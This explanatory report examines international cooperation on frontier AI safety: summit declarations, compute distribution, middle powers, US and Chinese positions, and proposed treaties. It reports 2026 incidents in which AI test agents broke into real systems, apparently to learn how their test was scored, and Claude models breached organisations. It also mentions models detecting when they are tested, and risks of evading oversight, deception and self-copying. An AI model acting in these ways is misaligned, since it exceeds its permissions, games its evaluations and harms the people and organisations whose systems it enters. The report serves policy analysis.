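# International cooperation on AI safety: what states can agree on and what smaller states can do

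## What an agreement on AI safety would have to settle

International cooperation on AI safety is the collective effort by governments to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). So far it consists of joint declarations, a UN scientific panel, a network of government testing bodies and many proposals for something stronger. Nearly all of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model becomes ordinary within about a year, so an agreement that listed models by name could be out of date before parliaments had ratified it.

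Governments can deal with many of AI's harms at home, for example by banning biased hiring software. The argument for international cooperation rests mostly on catastrophic risk, which *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues) defines as the possibility of severe, irreversible or globally disruptive harm to human societies.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Governments discuss misuse, loss of control and conflict between states. Misuse is the simplest of these: a person, group or state uses a capable model for a harmful purpose, such as attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon, and the model supplies skill that the attacker lacks. Ebner and colleagues mention detailed instructions for producing toxins and searches for exploitable flaws in open-source software.

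Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The UN's scientific panel on AI took up this risk in its first thematic brief (reported in WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the most ambitious version of the worry, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, each generation speeds up the next, and machines far more able than people could arrive before anyone has learned to govern them. The premise is contested, and the paper itself cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change much.

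They also describe how rivalry over AI could lead to war even if AI stays under human control. A race speeds up military AI, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis and may tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch decisions. Neither side can count the other's AI as it would count missiles, so both may believe they would win. A state that fears its rival is about to pull far ahead also has a reason to strike early. The political scientist James Fearon doubts part of this, because he expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear alone, justified or not, could make states quicker to attack. The experts Ebner and colleagues surveyed ranked military use as the most severe of the risks.

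Nobody knows how likely any of this is. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, by Nicolas Miailhe in The Korea Times, repeats that figure but acknowledges that scientists still disagree about the scale of the risk. States can cooperate without agreeing on a number, but a government that puts the risk at 15 percent will accept far heavier duties than one that puts it at 0.1 percent.

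In each case the harm can fall on a country that had no say in the model. People almost anywhere can use a model over the internet. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. An engineered disease spreads across borders on its own. So countries such as Kenya and Norway share the risk but get little of the profit, much of which goes to the country that hosts the developer.

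This was hypothetical until 2026, when it happened on a small scale. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test was scored. The attack ended on July 13, but according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one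 of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). None of these incidents came near catastrophe, and faulty test set-ups explain part of what happened, but governments now cite such episodes. In September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories pointed to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

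### Who holds the frontier

The usual measure of who can build frontier AI is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Miailhe attributes about 75% of the world's AI compute to the United States, 15% to China and 5% to the European Union, a split that many others repeat. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the same split, with "under 5%" for the EU, and credits the research organisation Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. The underlying data are older than the chart suggests and come from a catalogue of large chip clusters in which Epoch AI found, as of May 2025, about three-quarters of total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that the Chinese entries cover only verified systems and are therefore a lower bound.

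Epoch AI's newer estimate, *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), traces chips through customs records. It found that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share was 78% for the first half of 2026 alone, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but a smaller share of computing power because it relies on weaker ones. Epoch's earlier figure for China, 15%, covers known clusters at a single date, while the 10% covers chips acquired over several years, so the difference does not show a decline.

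China's total computing power is poorly known. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" through 2025 (the unit expresses every chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100). Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of everything China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at roughly 2.8 million, but only to within a factor of ten. That would be about 16% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, though ChinaTalk also counts chips that Chinese users reach remotely in other countries. These uncertainties don't put the American lead in doubt, but they do leave the size of China's share unsettled.

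Counts of models are less lopsided. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong with one each. Epoch AI's staff pick the "notable" models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, so the list is not limited to frontier models and does not measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models. In 2024, the United States and China released 73 such models and the rest of the world 13, according to *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank.

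Companies, rather than states, develop most leading AI models and own most of the computing power behind them. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. A government that signs an agreement on frontier AI is therefore making promises about how private firms will behave, and it needs some power over them to keep its word. The US government showed that it has such power in June 2026, when it ordered that foreign nationals lose access to Anthropic's strongest models. The European AI Forum, an industry body, responded angrily in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026).

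### Smaller states and middle powers

A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI, such as Canada, Germany or South Korea. ECFR's list also includes Australia, Britain, India, Japan and the EU as a bloc. Uppsala University (2026) prefers the term "AI bridge powers" for mid-sized economies that could pool their chips, energy, talent and data. A smaller state is one that cannot shape frontier AI alone. Singapore and Norway clearly qualify. For many purposes the middle powers do too, since Germany, for example, cannot set the terms alone either.

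A country's size is a poor guide to its place in AI. South Korea released more notable models in 2025 than all of Europe. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. The United Arab Emirates expects to host a five-gigawatt AI campus, the largest outside the United States. But the Emirati firm G42 will run it in partnership with American companies, and it is unclear how much of its computing capacity the Emirates could use.

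*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) illustrates this last difficulty. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records, for each country, what its companies do anywhere and what anyone does on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions and Swiss territory hosts one, whereas Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam's territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. A government has different options in the two cases, and Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link alone amounts to government control. A state can therefore be a middle power in diplomacy, a small one in AI models and a large one in a single component.

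### One sentence at four levels

States can agree on AI safety at four levels: a goal, a standard of responsible development, a way to check conduct, and a consequence for breach. The sentence "AI must remain under human control" means something very different at each level. The Call that Stubb and Støre launched uses nearly the same words, "human direction, oversight and control", quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Twenty-two leaders had endorsed it when the Hindustan Times reported on it, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France.

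A government can endorse the goal of human control of AI without changing a law, and governments have signed similar statements at a series of AI summits. This is easy partly because the goal leaves its main words undefined. "Control" might mean that a person approves every action, that a person can switch the system off, or merely that a person chose its aims. "Human" doesn't specify which people have control, so a regime that uses AI to watch its citizens also meets the goal. Miailhe recalls that the leading powers, the United States and China, agreed on a narrower version in November 2024: nobody should delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. That agreement is more definite because it names the decision, but it didn't provide for inspections.

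A standard turns the goal into requirements for developers. For human control, a developer might have to show before release that operators can interrupt the model in the middle of a task, that it does not evade monitoring, and that it stays within its permissions. The Call asks companies for transparent safety protocols, mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators. Governments would still have to decide which models the standard covers, which tests count, what result is a failure and who may declare one. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies already set thresholds above which they promise extra caution, but Miailhe notes that each company picks its own and that they move them as competition intensifies. Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often off target, so even states that agree on a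 threshold in good faith could find that the test does not measure it.

The incidents of 2026 make the standard even harder to write. Those agents entered real systems during tests, and a duty to test before release would not address this. A standard that did would have to govern how developers run experiments inside the laboratory, where companies guard trade secrets and governments may have military work of their own.

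Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre likened the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the comparison is strained when it comes to verification. That agency's inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which they can weigh, and they could not weigh a model. To confirm that a foreign developer keeps its AI under control, an inspector would have to know that the list of models is complete, that the model being tested is the one in use, and that its good behaviour under test carries over to ordinary work. Chips are the nearest thing to a countable material, but the top of Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled is more than five times the bottom. Even an honest developer's word may not be enough, since OpenAI needed a week to trace the July attack to its own agents. Ebner and colleagues conclude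 that cooperation is most feasible for now on capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risk, because none of these obliges anyone to hand over sensitive details. They are probably right, but none of these measures amounts to verification.

If inspectors found a company running a model that its staff could not reliably shut down, someone would have to rule that this was a breach, and the breach would need a consequence, which could be publicity, the loss of chips or markets, or the release of the other parties from their own promises. The Call does not go nearly that far. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which it does not name. Such a meeting would depend on what a model can do, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Penalties are also poorly suited to catastrophes,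 because a state harmed by an illegal tariff can win compensation afterwards, but no penalty can undo an engineered pandemic or recall a system that nobody can stop. The consequence would have to come earlier, for a skipped test or a refused inspection, and it would have to apply to the states that have the most compute and so the least to fear from being shut out.

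## What states have agreed so far

Governments have issued joint declarations on AI at four summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. These declarations are political statements and create no legal duty. The last column of the table gives the level of agreement each one reached.

| Summit | Signatories | Refusals and absences | Words on the gravest risks | Duty created | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
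| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None known | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | Goal |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland, which signed at Bletchley, are on neither list | "severe risks", such as help with weapons or evasion of human oversight | None, but ministers planned to propose risk thresholds | Goal, with a plan for a standard |
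| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States: regulation could slow innovation. Britain: national interest, and a text too weak on security | None; the only risks named are to "information integrity" | None | Goal |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye, which signed earlier texts, are not on the list | None; the words "risk" and "safety" do not occur | None | Goal, limited to "secure" and "trustworthy" AI |

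### From safety to impact

The summit at Bletchley Park, in England, had an unusually narrow subject. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts that the British hosts concentrated on extreme risks from the most advanced models, while bodies such as the UN and the G20 were already discussing AI's wider effects on society. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, signatories including the United States and China warned of catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and the difficulty of keeping AI aligned with human intent. They were much vaguer about what they would do, agreeing to build a shared understanding of the risks and to write domestic policies that allowed for "national circumstances". They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility"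 for safety but did not commit to enforcing it.

On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China went a little further. In a statement published in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic recognised the importance of working together on safety testing.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. They also agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. The next day, ministers from 27 countries signed a statement, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. It comes closer to a standard than any other summit text. The ministers described what would count as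 a severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, or escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

China's absence from the Seoul lists is hard to interpret. The leaders promised to protect "democratic values", which Beijing would have found awkward, but the ministers left that phrase out and China is missing from their list too. Brazil and Ireland are also missing, and Ireland's absence doesn't suggest that it had changed its mind about AI risk.

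Companies promised more than governments did at the Seoul summit. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each said it would publish thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Government leaders noted the commitments in their declaration but did not offer to check whether companies kept them.

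The Paris statement did not include the proposals on thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits and wrote mostly about access to AI, energy, jobs, open models and the danger of a few firms dominating the market (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The version in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". So military use, the most severe risk in Ebner and colleagues' survey, was outside the summits' scope from the start. The EU's member states approved the statement as a non-binding instrument four days before the summit, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

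Even so, the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Americans gave no immediate reason, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters, though they had warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to the Oman Observer. Britain's refusal was more surprising because it had started the series. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the country would only sign initiatives in its national interest. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives the government's fuller explanation, that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. This complaint about too little substance was the opposite of the American concern about too much regulation.

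The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) no longer mentions the gravest risks. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and is mainly about skills, infrastructure, science and economic growth. On security, the signatories agreed that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks that anyone may use. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

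The United States signed this time, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit a day before the declaration came out, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government evidently did not consider the declaration to be global governance. Three more countries then joined, bringing the total to 91 endorsements, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). About 118 countries had taken part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so many attended without signing.

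The companies' promises changed in the same way. In New Delhi they made another set of voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). These ask for data on how people use AI, according to *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026). Such data could help governments understand how AI is affecting their labour markets, but the commitments have little to do with the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model.

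### Why the warnings disappeared

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, the number of signatory countries tripled and the word "catastrophic" was dropped. The first change may explain the second, since countries with little AI of their own worry about whether they will get access to it, and a text for 89 governments has to cover their concerns too. The UN secretary-general warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in a speech published by the United Nations. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes how India, the first host from the Global South, deliberately turned the agenda towards development. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think-tank in Mumbai, offers the related explanation that countries perceive the risk differently depending on how developed their own AI industry is (quoted in Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety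 Architecture*, 2026).

This explains why the declarations took up development, but not why they dropped the warning about catastrophe. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and India all signed the warning at Bletchley and the more detailed one that ministers issued in Seoul. Both texts also cover digital divides and help for developing countries, so one document can address both subjects. The original group did not resist the change either. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text. If newcomers had weakened the declaration against the founders' wishes, some founders would probably have declined to sign. Britain did something similar in Paris, but it signed the even weaker New Delhi text a year later.

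The drafting history also counts against the idea that new members were responsible. Negotiators renamed a planned "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and outside pressure seems to have softened other provisions, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The final text also omits "inclusivity", a central theme of the Indian prime minister's speech, and poorer countries had no reason to want that word removed. The pressure most likely came from the United States, which had refused the "inclusive" Paris statement but accepted this one, though this is an inference.

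Whoever softened the text did so fairly early. A revised draft from 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the new name and the final wording of the paragraph on security. India later delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, but it did not cut that paragraph to get them.

The consensus on risk weakened in that governments became less willing to put it into a joint text, but they don't necessarily take the risk less seriously. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration has objected to international rules more than to the idea that AI can be dangerous. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers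 would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* observed that safety was still discussed in New Delhi, even though the event was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". In September 2026, the leaders who endorsed the Call for Control put the language of human control into a text of their own.

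### The evidence that governments share

The Bletchley summit also set up a panel of scientists to write an International AI Safety Report, which has continued even though the summits' theme changed. The latest edition (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, have a member on the report's advisory panel.

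BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises the main findings of the report, which has 220 pages and 1,451 references. About 23% of high-performing AI tools for biology had potential for misuse, and AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. Models had also learned to detect when they were being tested, which is a serious problem for any standard based on tests.

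These findings give negotiators from different countries a common description of what AI systems can do. A diplomat who doubts that AI can help with hacking now has to dispute a large body of evidence. The findings don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, because evidence that a tool could be misused doesn't show that an attack would succeed. They also offer limited guidance on which safety measures work. An update from November 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described better techniques for training and monitoring models, but found that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

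Governments share this evidence only in a limited sense, too. They nominated the report's advisers, but the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major UN climate assessment line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the facts later. A government whose expert advised on the AI report is still free to reject any sentence in it. The UN's scientific panel on AI is a separate body with a different mandate.

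The report also falls behind events. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so five months after it came out. Shorter updates now come out between the annual editions for this reason, but a shared evidence base in this field will always be somewhat out of date by the time ministers meet to discuss it.

### Similar rules in different capitals

States might be closer to agreement than the summit texts suggest. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think-tank, launched its report *The Essential Convergence* in Geneva in July 2026. The report argues that the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are adopting "complementary approaches" to the most severe risks, in the words of ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*. It lists four such risks: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass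 manipulation, and an irreversible loss of human control.

The method is to compare national policies and look for common elements. South Korea's AI law uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a reference point for the most powerful systems. GCSP reports that a Chinese standards committee has a special tier near the same figure. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress uses a comparable one. These figures are similar even though the three countries have very different ideas about regulation. The think-tank's president, Sundeep Waslekar, proposes a common threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, along with shared testing standards and a register of dangerous incidents.

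These examples are weaker evidence that states are converging than they first appear, because they differ in legal force and some do not come from national governments. On testing before release, the EU has binding obligations for the most capable models, while the American scheme is voluntary and expressly rejects mandatory licensing. The Chinese evidence includes a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab, a research laboratory. The Emirati evidence is the internal policy of G42, a company that could drop it without consulting any government. On incident reporting, the American examples are laws in California and New York.

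Even the status of the laws is unclear. GCSP counts Brazil and South Korea among the countries that have passed them, while the Strategic Foresight Group's own summary describes both as still "developing legislative approaches".

A search for common elements is also likely to find some, because almost any government that writes a policy on frontier AI will mention hackers and biological weapons. Their appearance in eight policies is therefore weak evidence that the eight governments would accept the same rule. It would be more informative to ask whether one government would trust another's test results, or what each requires of a developer once a model crosses the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could trigger a legal duty in one country and only a recommendation in another. If one country set its threshold at the bottom of Waslekar's range and another at the top, a model could use almost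 ten times the compute that triggers scrutiny in the first country and still avoid scrutiny in the second.

The same wording can also cover different fears. The account of the report published by ICT4Peace describes mass manipulation as a threat to "democratic processes". China's government also worries about AI's effect on public opinion, but not because it wants to protect competitive elections. A GCSP heading calls the four risks "the four risks nobody disputes", but the text under it acknowledges that loss of control is "the most debated" of them.

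In an agreement, each government expects something of the others and has grounds to complain if it doesn't get it. Identical national policies alone don't provide those grounds. France and Japan both forbid drunk driving, but either could raise its alcohol limit without breaking a promise to the other. The difference matters especially for AI, because a government that slows its own developers down wants assurance that its rivals will do the same, and parallel national rules don't provide it.

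The New Delhi declaration is a rough test of the claim that the report's eight jurisdictions had already converged on four extreme risks. Seven of them, all except South Africa, endorsed the declaration only five months before the report appeared. It mentions none of the four risks, although naming them in a non-binding text should have been easy if the jurisdictions already agreed on them.

The report's defenders can reasonably answer that cooperation seldom begins with a treaty. GCSP points out that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance started with narrow, practical measures, and that larger structures grew out of them. Its director, Thomas Greminger, adds in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, so self-preservation may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He also describes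 international efforts so far as "mostly disjointed and reactive". The Strategic Foresight Group's report proposes an agreement, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, and does not claim that one already exists. The overlap it found would make the compact easier to negotiate, because officials who already regulate similar things can at least understand each other's drafts, but that overlap falls well short of agreement between the United States and China.

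### Where agreement stops

Nearly all governments accept that the benefits of AI should reach everyone, that AI should be secure and trustworthy, and that countries should cooperate on it voluntarily. The United States, China, Britain, Russia and Iran have all endorsed these principles. A smaller group of 29 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, has also accepted that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and that its developers have a special responsibility to prevent it. Governments expressed support for human oversight at Bletchley and again in Seoul, but that support is absent from the Paris text and from the latest summit declaration, issued in New Delhi, which does not include keeping AI under human control among its stated goals.

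States have agreed on goals but very little else. The Seoul ministers planned a standard, and the companies wrote their own. No summit has produced a way to check compliance or punish breaches. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly found that many initiatives across the field rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but it is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

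In response, some advocates would ask states to bind themselves on much less. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest of banking regulation to each country. ICT4Peace (2026), a technology and security foundation, proposes the same approach for AI. Binding rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and only in systems above a threshold of compute and capability. States would first have to agree on that threshold, a task the Seoul ministers set themselves in 2024.

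## The view that the United States and China will decide

Many people expect the United States and China to decide how the world handles frontier AI, whatever other states sign. American and Chinese companies train most of the models that would cross a threshold for dangerous AI, so little would change if 89 governments adopted one and the two countries ignored it. People who hold this view disagree about what should follow. The US government wants to stay ahead and rejects global rules. Others think the race between the two countries is the danger, and that only the two governments together can stop it.

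### The American case against global rules

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He added that his government would encourage the technology rather than restrain it, according to a Xinhua report in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He calls the technology "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. His officials use the new term for AI in general, whereas researchers reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people.

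Kratsios gave the reasons at the Security Council the next day. He said the US government already tests new models with the leading companies, coordinates the repair of software flaws and has clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He therefore saw no reason to pause development or build new global structures, and he warned that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" (Anews, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). He also said that Americans' elected representatives should make the rules for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

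Trump's main concern is the rivalry with China, since he believes that whoever wins at superintelligence wins altogether. Supporters of this view argue that the country with the best AI will gain a large economic and military advantage, and that the United States is ahead. In their view, a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leader most, because countries further behind have not reached the limit yet. China would therefore gain from a global limit even if it obeyed, and would gain more if it cheated. Supporters can also argue that a broken promise is harder to hide in a country with independent courts and a free press than in a one-party state, so the same rule would bind Americans more tightly. Anyone who proposes an agreement has to address these serious worries.

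But Trump's own estimate of the American lead weakens the argument. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, he put the lead at a year or a year and a half at least, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and said that a leader doesn't open up its technology to a rival. The longer the lead, the weaker the fear of being overtaken is as a reason for haste. A country eighteen months ahead could spend three months on extra safety tests and still be more than a year ahead.

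The administration also invites other states to buy American AI. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, promised that American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure abroad: "They build it; it's yours." He reminded the audience that Trump had repealed the previous administration's export rule, which put India in a "second tier", as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported. A government can accept this offer without joining any global body, but it would still depend on decisions made in Washington. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres there. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that companies with headquarters in the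 United States are exempt. Shipments to a Malaysian firm may therefore need a licence when shipments to an American firm's data centre in Malaysia do not.

Few other leaders at the UN took Trump's side in public. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a shared framework with independent oversight, and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said it would be unforgivable not to regulate the big technology companies. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted more cooperation on AI in defence and cybersecurity, but said France would take part in the race. Even the firms that Trump wants to protect from global rules disagreed with him. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were heading to the UN that week to ask for oversight. Their request makes it harder to argue that the leading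 developers see any international cooperation as a threat to their lead. It doesn't prove that global rules would work, and large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford.

### The White House accord

A week after the UN speeches, Trump presented an American alternative, a one-page voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with him on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangement.

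Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models during training as well as after release, and to make sure that the models do not break into technical systems, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A rule about testing before release would miss some of this. OpenAI's agents broke into technical systems during a test in July.

How much protection this gives depends on the auditors, but the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. Two companies could pass very different audits and both claim to have complied. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly and write shared standards, which might later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but for now nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that broke it would face no set penalty. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

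Even a perfect domestic scheme would not give a Kenyan official who worries about an American model the right to see its audit, or assure a Chinese official that American developers are holding back.

### A deal to stop the race

Others think nobody can win this rivalry. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) compared the race to superintelligence with the Cuban missile crisis and argued that countries could only hope to survive it. He still wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, while staying open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence, and perhaps to a deal that both sides could verify.

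The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California, has set out what such a deal might contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that developers are not on track to learn how to make a superintelligence share human aims before they build one. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify stopping until somebody has solved this, which could take decades. Their draft treaty would ban superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how close a given project is to that point, the treaty would also treat any unauthorised work above certain limits as an attempt to build it.

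The main limits apply to the amount of computing that a developer uses in training, measured in FLOP:

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer must report it in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
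| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are very strict. MIRI's ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that South Korea's AI law uses as its reference point. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but companies could not train better general-purpose ones. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safer uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

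Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft limits the computing used in training. They set the limit low partly because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years, and the ban would no longer cover it. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, which they admit is "normally a bad idea".

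Developers could evade a limit on training if they had chips that nobody knew about. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. Scher and colleagues worry less about smaller clusters because even 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspections, interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers would help expose cheating.

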